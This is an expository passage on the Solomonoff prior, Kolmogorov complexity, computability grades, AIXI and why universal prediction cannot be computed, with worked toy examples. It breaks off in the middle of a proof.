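# The uncomputable Solomonoff prior and definitions of intelligence without computational limits

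## Programs, description length and agents

The Solomonoff prior is a probability distribution over everything an observer might see. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the 1960s as a general answer to the problem of induction, which is how to predict future observations from past ones. The prior mixes every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Two definitions of intelligence build on it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) scores an agent by the reward it earns across all environments that a program can describe, with more weight on simpler ones. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, measures how much longer the shortest equally successful program is than a description of the goal and beliefs that explain the agent's behaviour. Neither definition limits the time or memory an agent may use.

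The Solomonoff prior is built entirely from programs, but no program can compute it. The mixture has infinitely many terms, and some of the programs behind them run forever without giving any sign that they will. This is a drawback for making predictions, but it can be useful for defining intelligence. "Do whatever best serves this goal under the Solomonoff prior" is a short description of behavior that no program can carry out, and a definition of intelligence can use this difference between what can be described briefly and what can be computed.

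### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. The version in Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) has an endless tape of cells, each blank or holding a 0 or a 1; a head that scans one cell at a time; a finite number of internal states; and a list of rules. For a given state and scanned symbol, a rule specifies an action (write something, or move one cell left or right) and the next state. The machine halts when no rule applies.

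Suppose a machine has two rules. In state A on a 1, move right and stay in A; in state A on a blank, write a 1 and go to state B. If the machine starts in state A at the left end of a row of 1s, it moves to the end of the row, adds one more 1 and halts, because it has no rule for state B. If the second rule is instead "in state A on a blank, move right and stay in A", the head keeps moving right along the empty tape forever.

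A Turing machine has a finite list of rules, so the list can be written as a string of bits, and all Turing machines can be numbered T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can run any program. Given a number i and an input x, it does what Tᵢ would do on x. Programming languages such as Python and Lisp are universal in the same sense, ignoring the memory limits of real computers.

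The halting problem is the best-known question about this list that no program can answer: does machine Tᵢ halt on input x? Suppose some machine D always gave the right answer. We could then build a second machine that takes a number i, runs D to find out whether Tᵢ halts on input i, and does the opposite, looping forever if D outputs yes and halting if D outputs no. This second machine is also on the list, say at number d. On input d it halts exactly if it does not halt, so D cannot exist. Running a program that halts will eventually show that it halts, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program never will.

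### Three grades of computability

The halting problem separates three classes of functions. The function h(p) equals 1 if program p halts and 0 if it does not.

A function is computable if some program always halts with the answer, or with an approximation to any requested accuracy. The function h is not computable, but the number π is, because a program can output any requested number of its digits and then halt.

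A function f is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below. The formal definition in Legg's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) requires a computable function g(x, i) that never decreases as i grows and converges to f(x). The function h is lower semicomputable because a program can start with the guess 0, run p, and raise the guess to 1 if p halts. The guess never falls and eventually equals h(p), but a guess of 0 may still change to 1 even after a billion steps. A function is upper semicomputable if a program can approximate it from above, with guesses that never rise. If a function is both lower and upper semicomputable, the two bounds converge to its value, so the function is computable.

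A function is limit-computable if a program's guesses converge to its value, even if they rise and fall along the way. An example is h(p) − h(q), where h is 1 for a program that halts and 0 for one that doesn't. The guess starts at 0 while both programs run side by side. If p halts, the guess rises to 1, and if q halts later, it falls back to 0. No program can approach this difference only from below for every p and q. When p halts, the difference is 1 − h(q), so if the guesses could only rise towards it, a guess above 0 would show that q never halts. Since running q reveals if it does halt, this would solve the halting problem.

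Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare a program for a limit-computable function to an anytime algorithm. One can stop it at any time and take the current guess, which is close to the truth if the program has run for long enough, but there is no way to tell whether it has. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that a lower semicomputable function at least guarantees that each guess is no worse than the last, while a limit-computable function lacks this guarantee. Leike and Hutter add that an ordinary Turing machine cannot converge to functions outside the limit-computable class, even in the limit, because doing so requires a machine with access to answers about halting.

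### Probability over sequences

The hypotheses in the Solomonoff prior are about sequences of bits, since any data can be encoded as bits. A probability measure ν on such sequences assigns to each finite string x the probability ν(x) that the sequence begins with x. The empty string must have probability 1, and every x must satisfy ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1), because a sequence that begins with x continues with either 0 or 1. The uniform measure, which describes a fair coin, gives every string of t bits the probability 2⁻ᵗ.

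Legg considers three hypotheses about a coin, that it has two tails, that it has two heads, or that it is fair. Each has a prior weight, meaning its weight before any data arrive, of 1/3. The coin then lands heads four times in a row. The probability of that result is 0, 1 and 1/16 under the three hypotheses, so their weights become 0, 16/17 and 1/17. For the next toss, the weighted mixture of hypotheses gives heads a probability of 16/17 × 1 + 1/17 × 1/2, or 33/34. The Solomonoff prior applies the same principle to infinitely many hypotheses.

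A computable measure can generate sequences that are not computable. No program outputs a typical infinite sequence of fair coin tosses, but the probability of each string of t bits, 2⁻ᵗ, is trivial to compute. Hypotheses can therefore be restricted to computable measures and still describe random processes.

### Kolmogorov complexity

To favour simple hypotheses one needs a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine produce x:

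K(x) = min { length of p : the machine outputs x when it runs p }.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be compressed by more than ten bits.

By convention the programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. Bédard proves that if each member of such a set has weight 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length, the weights add up to at most one (Kraft's inequality), so they can serve as probabilities. For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 are self-delimiting, and their weights add up to 2⁻¹ + 2⁻² + 2⁻³ + 2⁻³ = 1.

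K is upper semicomputable. One can run all programs in parallel and record the shortest that has produced x so far, but a shorter one may still be running, and because of the halting problem there is no general way to tell whether it will finish. Every finite string has a program, such as one that contains the string and prints it. An infinite object may have no program, in which case K is infinite. One example is the sequence whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 otherwise.

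All of this depends on a choice of universal machine. According to the invariance theorem, which *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) traces to independent work by Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin between 1964 and 1966, the choice matters only up to a constant. If K₁ and K₂ are the complexities on two universal machines, there is a number c such that |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c for every x. The proof is one line: if q is the program that makes the second machine simulate the first, then q followed by the shortest program for x on the first machine is a program for x on the second, so K₂(x) ≤ K₁(x) + length of q, and the same holds with the machines exchanged. For programming languages, q is an interpreter for one language written in the other. (The proof assumes machines that accept one another's programs unaltered after such a prefix. A machine that insists on reading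 every bit twice can run anything, but it doubles all the complexities.)

The theorem fixes two machines and lets x vary, so it puts very little constraint on how the complexity of a single x changes from machine to machine. For any string, however irregular, one can build a machine that prints it on the input 0 and, on any input that begins with 1, passes the rest to an ordinary universal machine. That string then has a complexity of one bit, and no other string's complexity rises by more than one bit. A machine can also make a simple string complex. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a machine designed so that a string of n zeros is more complex than any other string of that length. As Sterkenburg summarizes, the difference between two machines can be arbitrarily large for a single given sequence, but the complexity per bit converges if one fixes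 the machines first and lets the sequence grow.

Kolmogorov expected the complexities assigned by different "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That difference is negligible for a file of a billion bits, but if a hypothesis of complexity K has weight 2^(−K), a difference of even a hundred bits changes the weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

### Agents and environments

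Unlike a predictor, an agent acts, and its actions affect what it observes next. In the standard setting, which Legg and Hutter take from reinforcement learning, an agent and an environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r between 0 and 1. The history is the record so far, a₁o₁r₁a₂o₂r₂…. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a distribution over actions, for every history. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward for every history of actions and observations.

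Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. In each cycle the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. The observation is the number of heads, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. With fair coins, always guessing 1 wins half the time, while always guessing 0 or always guessing 2 wins a quarter of the time. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.8, two heads come up 64 per cent of the time and one head only 32 per cent, so a good agent keeps count of the results and changes its guess to 2.

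To compare policies one has to decide how to value early and late rewards. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 in every cycle after that. After 100 cycles the first has collected about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 the second is ahead, by 936 to 900. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward i cycles ahead by γⁱ for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten cycles away counts as 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.42, and little beyond 20 cycles matters. The value of a policy π in an environment μ is then the expected value of the discounted sum,

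V = (1/Γ) · E[ γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ],

where Γ = γ + γ² + γ³ + … keeps the result between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all histories that π and μ could produce together, each weighted by its probability. At γ = 0.95 the steady agent is worth about 0.9 and the explorer about 0.21. At γ = 0.999 the explorer is worth about 0.94 and the order reverses.

A utility function U scores whole histories. The discounted sum of rewards is one example. Another could score the coin player by whether she ever wins three times in a row, whatever the rewards. When the environment supplies the rewards, the goal is part of the environment. With a separate utility function, the same environment can be paired with many goals.

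The Kolmogorov complexity K(π) of a policy π is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Such a program takes any history and halts with the action or, if the policy is random, with the action probabilities to any requested accuracy. If no such program exists, K(π) is infinite. For example, an agent with two buttons might press the left one in cycle n if the nth program halts and the right one if it does not. This policy has infinite Kolmogorov complexity, even though the previous sentence describes it completely. A program whose guesses about the correct button eventually converge does not compute the policy, because the agent has to press a button before it knows whether the guesses have settled.

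### Where a limit on computation can enter

A definition of intelligence can restrict computation in four different places.

1. The hypotheses or environments. Legg and Hutter admit only computable environments. A computer could not run a test in any other kind, they argue, and most of the others would have little structure for an agent to learn.
2. The agent being judged. Here Legg and Hutter set no limit. Their π may be an algorithm, a function that no program computes, or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.
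3. The rival policies with which a definition compares the agent. Legg and Hutter's score involves no rivals. Kosoy's does, and she counts each rival by its Kolmogorov complexity, so that a policy without a program is infinitely long and can never undercut one that has a program.
4. The evaluator who works out the score. Legg and Hutter's score depends on K, and therefore no evaluator can compute it. They accept this on the ground that they are offering a definition and not a test, and they point to randomness as a precedent: mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, and in practice people run a finite number of statistical tests.

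The limits also differ in strength. Requiring that something be computable excludes only what no program can do in any amount of time, so it allows a program that would need longer than the age of the universe to produce its first bit. A resource-bounded definition is stricter because it explicitly limits or penalizes the use of time or memory. A definition can be strict in one of the four places and set no limit in another.

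## How the Solomonoff prior is built from programs

One hundred tosses of a fair coin, with heads recorded as 1, produce a string of one hundred 1s with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰, the same as any other string of that length. Yet anyone who saw that string would suspect that a simple rule had produced it. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, use this example to motivate Solomonoff's proposal, which is to toss the coin for the bits of a program instead of the bits of the data. If some programming language has a twenty-bit program that prints 1s forever, random tosses produce that program with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so it is a much more likely source of the string than direct coin tossing.

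### Random input to a monotone machine

The construction uses a monotone machine, which is a Turing machine with separate tapes for input, output and scratch work. It reads its input in one direction only and cannot erase its output, so the output can only grow, possibly forever. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output of a universal monotone machine begins with x when its input tape is filled with fair coin tosses.

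To write this as a sum, call p a minimal program for x if the machine has read exactly p at the moment it writes the last bit of x. The machine always does the same thing on the same input, so no minimal program for x is the beginning of another, and their probabilities add up:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p for x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The programs need not halt, and they may print anything at all after x.

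In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) distinguish two kinds of program in this sum: deterministic programs, which fix their whole output, and samplers, which contain instructions for a random process and keep reading the input tape as coin tosses. Because of the samplers, the prior covers random processes as well as fixed patterns.

### A machine with five programs

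Consider a toy machine that accepts only five codewords.

| Codeword | What the machine does | Prior weight | Probability of 11 | Weight after 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | prints 1111… forever | 1/2 | 1 | 16/21 |
| 10 | prints 1010… forever | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | copies the rest of the input tape | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/21 |
| 1110 | prints 11, then runs forever without printing | 1/16 | 1 | 2/21 |
| 1111 | prints 110110… forever | 1/16 | 1 | 2/21 |

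Each prior weight is the chance that coin tosses produce the corresponding codeword. The minimal programs for the string 11 are 0, 11011, 1110 and 1111, so M(11) = 1/2 + 1/32 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 21/32. Dividing each term by 21/32 gives the weights in the last column.

The prediction for the bit after 11 depends on the probabilities of the two longer strings. M(111) is 1/2 + 1/64 = 33/64, and M(110) is 1/64 + 1/16 = 5/64. The probability of a 1 after 11 is M(111)/M(11) = 33/42, about 0.79, and the probability of a 0 is 5/42, about 0.12. If a 0 comes, it rules out the program that prints only 1s. The repeating pattern 110 then has weight 4/5 and the copier 1/5, so the probability that the next bit is a 1 becomes 4/5 + 1/10 = 0.9.

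### Why probability leaks away

The predictions 33/42 and 5/42 add up to 38/42. The missing 4/42 is the share of the program 1110, which has printed 11 and will never print more. M is therefore a semimeasure, a probability assignment whose total may be less than one. It satisfies M(x) ≥ M(x0) + M(x1), while a measure would require equality.

In the toy machine, one could delete the stalled program. A universal machine has infinitely many programs like it, and no algorithm can determine which programs define true probability measures (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*).

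The leak occurs after every string. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that the leaked share of M(x) is at least c · 2^(−K(n)), where n is the length of x and c is a positive constant that depends only on the machine. Any program whose output begins with x can be made to stop right after x by putting the instruction "run what follows until it has printed n bits, then stop" in front of it. The instruction adds a fixed number of bits plus K(n) bits to specify n, so the programs that stop right after x have at least c · 2^(−K(n)) of the total weight.

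### The same prior as a mixture of hypotheses

Every program for a universal monotone machine consists of a self-delimiting codeword cᵢ, which selects the ith monotone machine Tᵢ, and an input for Tᵢ. Let νᵢ(x) be the probability that the output of Tᵢ begins with x when Tᵢ runs on coin tosses. Adding up the programs machine by machine gives

M(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−ℓ(cᵢ)) νᵢ(x).

This is a weighted mixture like the one for the coin with three hypotheses, but with infinitely many terms. The second construction starts from the mixture. It takes a list of hypotheses ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, … and gives the ith the weight 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the Kolmogorov complexity of its number on the list:

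M(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−K(i)) νᵢ(x).

By Kraft's inequality the weights add up to at most one.

Ideally the list would contain exactly the computable measures. There are only countably many of them, since each has a program, but no program can list them all and nothing else. Sterkenburg explains why using functions on the natural numbers. Suppose a program could list exactly the functions that are computable on every input, as f₁, f₂, f₃, …. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable on every input, but it differs from each fₙ at the input n, so it is missing from the list. There is no contradiction if the list may also include programs that run forever on some inputs, because fₙ(n) may then be undefined.

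A program can list all monotone machines as long as the list includes those that stall. The hypotheses that these machines define are the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and the standard mixture ranges over all of them. They include every computable measure, but also hypotheses whose probabilities no program can compute. For example, a machine might read a self-delimiting program from its input tape, run it, and print 1s forever if that program halts. The probability that this machine prints anything is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, which is not computable. So "a mixture of all computable hypotheses" is accurate only if "computable" means that a program can generate the data from coin tosses, not that it can compute the probabilities.

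Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, mixed different classes of hypotheses. According to Sterkenburg, one of several models in Solomonoff's 1964 paper mixed only the computable measures, and Solomonoff noted that this mixture was not itself computable. It therefore lies outside the class it mixes, but it is a true measure with no leak. Around 1970 Levin made the theory rigorous and used the lower semicomputable semimeasures instead. His mixture, M, belongs to the class it mixes. Sterkenburg finds it more natural to assume that a computable measure generated the data than that a lower semicomputable semimeasure did, and sees little reason to prefer Levin's version once one has given up on a computable predictor.

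### In what sense the two constructions agree

Earlier work had shown that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues prove that they define exactly the same class of priors. The sum over machines above shows that every prior built from random programs is a mixture. Conversely, take any mixture whose weights are positive and lower semicomputable. One can build a universal machine that gives each Tᵢ a set of codewords whose probabilities add up to its weight wᵢ, adding codewords as the approximation to wᵢ rises. On coin tosses, this machine produces strings with exactly the probabilities of the mixture. (The empty string is an exception, because every output begins with it, while its probability under a mixture is less than one.)

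The theorem concerns the two classes as wholes, so for one fixed machine, the sum over programs may differ from the mixture with weights 2^(−K(i)), although each is at least a fixed fraction of the other. Priors from different universal machines are related in the same way, but Sterkenburg notes that for any two of them there are infinite sequences on which their predictions never converge.

The coin need not be fair either. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) repairs a gap in the proof by Wood and colleagues and shows that other random sources yield the same class of priors. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time works, as does any computable measure that gives each infinite sequence probability zero, provided that every machine's codeword can occur.

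Fair and biased coins give the same class of priors, which undermines a popular argument for the prior. With fair tosses, shorter programs are always more probable, which looks like a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. With the biased coin, a longer program can be more probable than a shorter one. A codeword of twenty heads has probability 0.12, while a codeword of two tails has probability 0.01.

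The weights 2^(−K(i)) do not single out a special prior either, because every Solomonoff prior can be written with them. This is Sterkenburg's reply to Hutter, who had argued that these weights are optimal because, up to a constant factor, they are at least as large as any other lower semicomputable weights. Whatever weights one starts with, one of the hypotheses on the list is itself the mixture with weights 2^(−K(i)). Distributing that hypothesis's weight among its components gives each hypothesis i a share proportional to 2^(−K(i)) without changing any prediction.

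### Dominance and the bounds on error

The prior's main guarantees follow from one line. If hypothesis νᵢ has weight wᵢ, then for every string x

M(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ νⱼ(x) ≥ wᵢ νᵢ(x),

because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. This property is dominance: M never assigns less than a fixed positive fraction of the probability that νᵢ assigns.

Dominance limits how much worse M can predict than any hypothesis in the mixture. The usual measure is log loss. A predictor that gave probability q to the bit that actually came up incurs a loss of −log₂ q bits, which is 0 if it was certain of that bit, 1 if it gave the bit probability 1/2, and about 6.6 if it gave it 1 per cent. Probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their losses add, and the total loss of νᵢ on x is −log₂ νᵢ(x). The excess loss of M is therefore

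−log₂ M(x) + log₂ νᵢ(x) ≤ −log₂ wᵢ.

With the weight 2^(−K), the bound equals the complexity of the hypothesis. For a hypothesis of 100 bits, the total loss of M is at most 100 bits more than that of the hypothesis, for every sequence x, whatever its length or source. If the hypothesis gives every correct bit probability 1, the total loss of M is at most 100 bits, so M gives the correct next bit a probability below 1/2 fewer than 100 times.

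A second bound, which Solomonoff published in 1978, requires that a computable measure μ really does generate the data. Let Sₙ be the expected squared difference between the probability that M gives to a 0 as the nth bit and the probability that μ gives to it. As Hutter and colleagues state the result,

S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ K(μ) · (ln 2)/2.

The bound on log loss also limits the squared error of M's predictions. In natural logarithms, the expected excess loss at each step is at least twice the squared difference between the predictions of M and μ. The total expected excess is at most K(μ) ln 2, so the expected squared differences add up to at most half that. If K(μ) is 100 bits, their sum is at most 34.7, so no more than 3,465 predictions can have an expected squared error of 0.01 or more, equivalent to being off by ten percentage points. With probability one, the predictions of M converge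 to those of μ.

The number 100 depends on the choice of universal machine. Weighting programs by simplicity affects only the size of the bounds, and any other positive weights would also give finite bounds. Sterkenburg therefore attributes the prior's success to dominance and doubts that Occam's razor helps explain it.

A semimeasure can be dominant without being a Solomonoff prior. Wood and colleagues take a dominant semimeasure, halve its values on all strings of two or more bits, and give the strings 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. The result is still dominant, but its probabilities for 0 and 1 sum to 1, which cannot happen in a Solomonoff prior. They leave open whether the extra properties of Solomonoff priors help with prediction.

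### Hypotheses with continuous parameters

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias between 0.01 and 0.99. Statisticians put a prior density on the bias and calculate the evidence, which is the average probability of the data over all possible values of the bias. Troiani and Murfet prove that M does as well as this integral, up to a constant factor, even though M has only countably many terms and no program can compute almost any of the possible biases. Their proof covers every "computable Bayesian model", in which the parameters lie in a bounded region, the probability of each outcome is computable and changes smoothly enough with the parameters, and no outcome's probability comes arbitrarily close to zero. The coin's bias is limited to between 0.01 and 0.99 to meet the last condition.

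They construct a single monotone machine that samples a parameter gradually. In their example, two parameters w₁ and w₂ lie in a unit square, and the probability that a bit is 1 is (4 + w₁ + w₂)/16. The machine draws the first bit as if the parameters lay at the centre of the square, where this probability is 5/16. Before the second bit, it picks one quarter of the square at random and moves to its centre. Before the third, it subdivides twice more in the same way, leaving a square with sides of length 1/8.

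The schedule keeps the error in the log probability at step t to at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, however long the data is, so the probability that the machine assigns to the data stays within a factor of e^(π²/6), about 5.2, of the evidence. The mixture includes this machine, so by dominance M is at least a fixed fraction of the evidence.

After n observations, the evidence of a well-behaved model with d parameters gives a loss about (d/2) log n higher than that of the best single parameter setting. For a million tosses of the coin, the difference is about ten bits. M's loss therefore exceeds that of the best setting by at most about ten bits plus a constant. This holds even if no program can compute the true bias, in which case Solomonoff's bound does not apply because there is no computable μ. When many parameter settings predict equally well, the learning coefficient,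 which depends on the geometry of the best settings, replaces d/2. The result is only an upper bound on M's loss, since other programs in the sum may predict the data better.

### Environments that respond to actions

For an agent, the hypotheses are environments. Write e for a percept (an observation together with its reward) and ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) for the probability of the percepts e₁…eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, note that the machine behind an environment may halt after a finite number of actions. Its probabilities therefore form a semimeasure over percepts for every sequence of actions, and later actions cannot change the probabilities of earlier percepts. The Solomonoff prior over environments is the mixture

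ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

Hutter's agent AIXI maximises expected reward under ξ. The proof of dominance is the same as before, so for every sequence of actions, ξ assigns any sequence of observations and rewards at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that the true environment μ assigns it.

The bounds on error now cover only the actions that the agent takes. Suppose two environments, with programs of 10 and 12 bits, respond identically to the left button and differently to the right one. Their prior weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, and this ratio stays the same as long as the agent presses only the left button.

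The prior ξ treats actions as inputs and does not assign them probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead uses hypotheses about whole universes, which predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

### How to interpret the missing probability

The leak affects which actions look best to an agent. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it has a 1/2 probability of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If the reward in cycle t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, because the lost probability contributes no reward. If the probabilities were rescaled so that nothing leaked, always choosing action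 2 would be worth 2, and the agent would prefer it.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the leak as the agent's estimate of its own probability of death. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. They also show that AIXI's estimate tends to zero along the history it experiences, whatever the true risk, but can remain high for actions it does not take.

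Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the leak tends to match a real chance of death. They consider it just as natural to treat the leak as complete ignorance about what comes next, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation. For the toy machine, the probability of a 1 after 11 could then be anywhere from 33/42 to 37/42. Wyeth and Hutter also show that this interpretation can make expected utilities somewhat easier to approximate.

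One can also treat the leak as a defect and rescale the predictions to add up to one, which gives 33/38 and 5/38 for the toy machine. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, and none that would keep the prior lower semicomputable.

Sterkenburg doubts that the prior's missing probability represents the chance that the world ends. A binary sequence can encode anything, including the end of the world, so the prior would not need missing probability to represent it. On this view, semimeasures are mainly a formal device, needed because a class of hypotheses without them would not contain its own mixture.

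## Why the Solomonoff prior cannot be computed

The probability that the Solomonoff prior gives to the correct next bit converges to one on every computable sequence. No computable predictor can do this for every such sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the proof in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to set formal rules for how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam set two requirements for a "cleverest possible" learning machine. It should eventually detect any pattern that a program can generate, and it should itself be computable. Putnam showed that no machine can meet both. In 1964 Solomonoff, who worked independently of Putnam but drew heavily on Carnap, proposed a prior that meets the first requirement.

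### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

A computable predictor is a program that receives the bits so far and returns the probability that the next bit is 1. Sterkenburg gives a short form of Putnam's argument, which uses any such predictor to build an infinite sequence of bits. The construction starts with the empty string and repeatedly runs the predictor on the bits so far. If the predictor returns a probability above one half, the next bit is 0. Otherwise, it is 1.

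The resulting sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and outputting the less likely bit at each step. But the predictor gives each bit of the sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit per step and it never learns the sequence. This is a diagonal argument. Like the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, it constructs a program that does the opposite of what a given machine outputs.

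Laplace's rule of succession is a simple predictor to try this on. After k ones in n bits, it assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1.

| Step | Ones so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit chosen | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 3/5 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
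| 6 | 3 of 5 | 4/7 | 0 | 1.22 |

The sequence is 101010…, a very simple pattern, but Laplace's rule only counts ones and ignores their order. The rule loses 7.1 bits over the first six steps and about 103 over the first hundred. One could repair it by mixing it half and half with a program that prints 101010…. The repaired predictor gives the first 1 a probability of 3/4, so the construction now starts with a 0. This rules out the added program, and Laplace's rule alone determines the rest, which gives 01101010…. Every further repair leaves some other sequence that the new predictor predicts badly.

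Now suppose that a mixture gives the weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the hypothesis that a particular sequence will occur. By the bound on log loss, the mixture loses at most 100 bits on that sequence, however long it runs. If the mixture were computable, the sequence in question could be the one built against the mixture itself, on which it loses at least 101 bits in 101 steps. Leike and Hutter write the contradiction as an inequality. If z is the sequence built against M, and w is its weight in the mixture, then for every t

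2⁻ᵗ ≥ M(z₁…zₜ) ≥ w > 0.

This cannot hold for large t, because 2⁻ᵗ eventually falls below w. The proof uses the assumption that M is computable only once, to show that z is computable and therefore that w is positive.

A program may be unable to determine whether a probability is above or below 1/2, because it computes real numbers only to a requested accuracy. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, therefore uses approximate probabilities to choose each bit. With an accuracy of 0.01, the chosen bit has a probability of at most 0.51 and adds at least 0.97 bits to the predictor's log loss. For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the contradiction then arises at step 103 instead of step 101.

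The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor it defeats, because its program is longer by only a fixed number of bits, c. If the predictor's program has 1,000 bits, M's total loss on the sequence is at most about 1,000 + c bits, while the predictor's loss grows without limit.

### The breadth of the class is the cause

The proof works for any positive weights that cover every computable sequence, not just Solomonoff's. It also applies to predictors that are not mixtures. To learn a sequence, a predictor must eventually give the correct bits probabilities above 1/2, but for any computable predictor, the proof constructs a computable sequence on which it never does. Any prior that learns every computable sequence is therefore uncomputable.

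A narrower class can have a computable mixture. Carnap, in his reply to Putnam, wanted to consider only "laws of finite span", in which the probability of the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. A program can compute a mixture of such laws. That mixture covers 101010…, but not Putnam's example, the law that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Putnam had argued that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so any adequate reconstruction of those methods must be able to as well. Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously.

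Putnam also believed that the failure was peculiar to methods like Carnap's, which derive every prediction from one fixed probability function. He contrasted them with a procedure that takes hypotheses in the order scientists propose them and predicts with the first one that fits all the data so far. This procedure is a simple program that eventually settles on any true computable hypothesis somebody proposes. But Sterkenburg points out that it depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so a supply that includes them all is uncomputable. A Bayesian mixture given the same supply also converges to any true hypothesis in it, so abandoning probabilities does not help.

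### Approximating the prior from below

Levin's class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains its own mixture M, so Putnam's construction must fail at some step for M. A program can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total each time some program p finishes printing x. The total never falls and converges to M(x). To choose the first bit against M, the construction has to determine whether M(1) is above 1/2. If it is, the total for M(1) eventually passes 1/2, but if it isn't, the program waits forever and the construction produces no first bit.

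Because of the leaked probability, we cannot compute an error bound for the running total that shrinks to zero. For a true measure, the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to one. If the lower bounds for these strings add up to 0.999, each is within 0.001 of its final value. Hutter uses this to show that every lower semicomputable measure is computable.

For a semimeasure, the sum of the lower bounds may never come close to one. In the toy machine with five programs, after every program that will ever print three bits has done so, the lower bound for 111 is 33/64 and those for the other seven strings add up to 27/64. The remaining 4/64 belongs to the program 1110, which has printed 11 and is still running. An observer who does not know that it has stalled can conclude only that M(111) lies between 33/64 and 37/64, and further waiting will not narrow this range.

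A prior that learns every computable sequence can be a true measure or lower semicomputable, but not both, because it would then be computable, which Putnam's argument rules out.

### The predictions are harder to compute than the prior

Prediction requires the quotient M(x1)/M(x), which can rise or fall as the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) rise. On the toy machine, suppose that the program 0 is the first to print 111. The totals for 11 and 111 are then both 1/2, so the estimated probability of a 1 after 11 is 1. After the programs 1110 and 1111 print 11, the total for 11 is 5/8 and the estimate falls to 0.8. The estimate falls to 0.76 when the copying program prints 11, then rises to 0.79, the true value, when that program prints 111.

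A better procedure might conceivably produce estimates that only rise. Leike and Hutter prove that none does, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof, a second diagonal argument. Assume that a program can approximate M's predictions from below. Such a program would eventually confirm any prediction above 1/2, though it could never confirm that a prediction is at most 1/2. This is already enough to build a sequence that M cannot learn:

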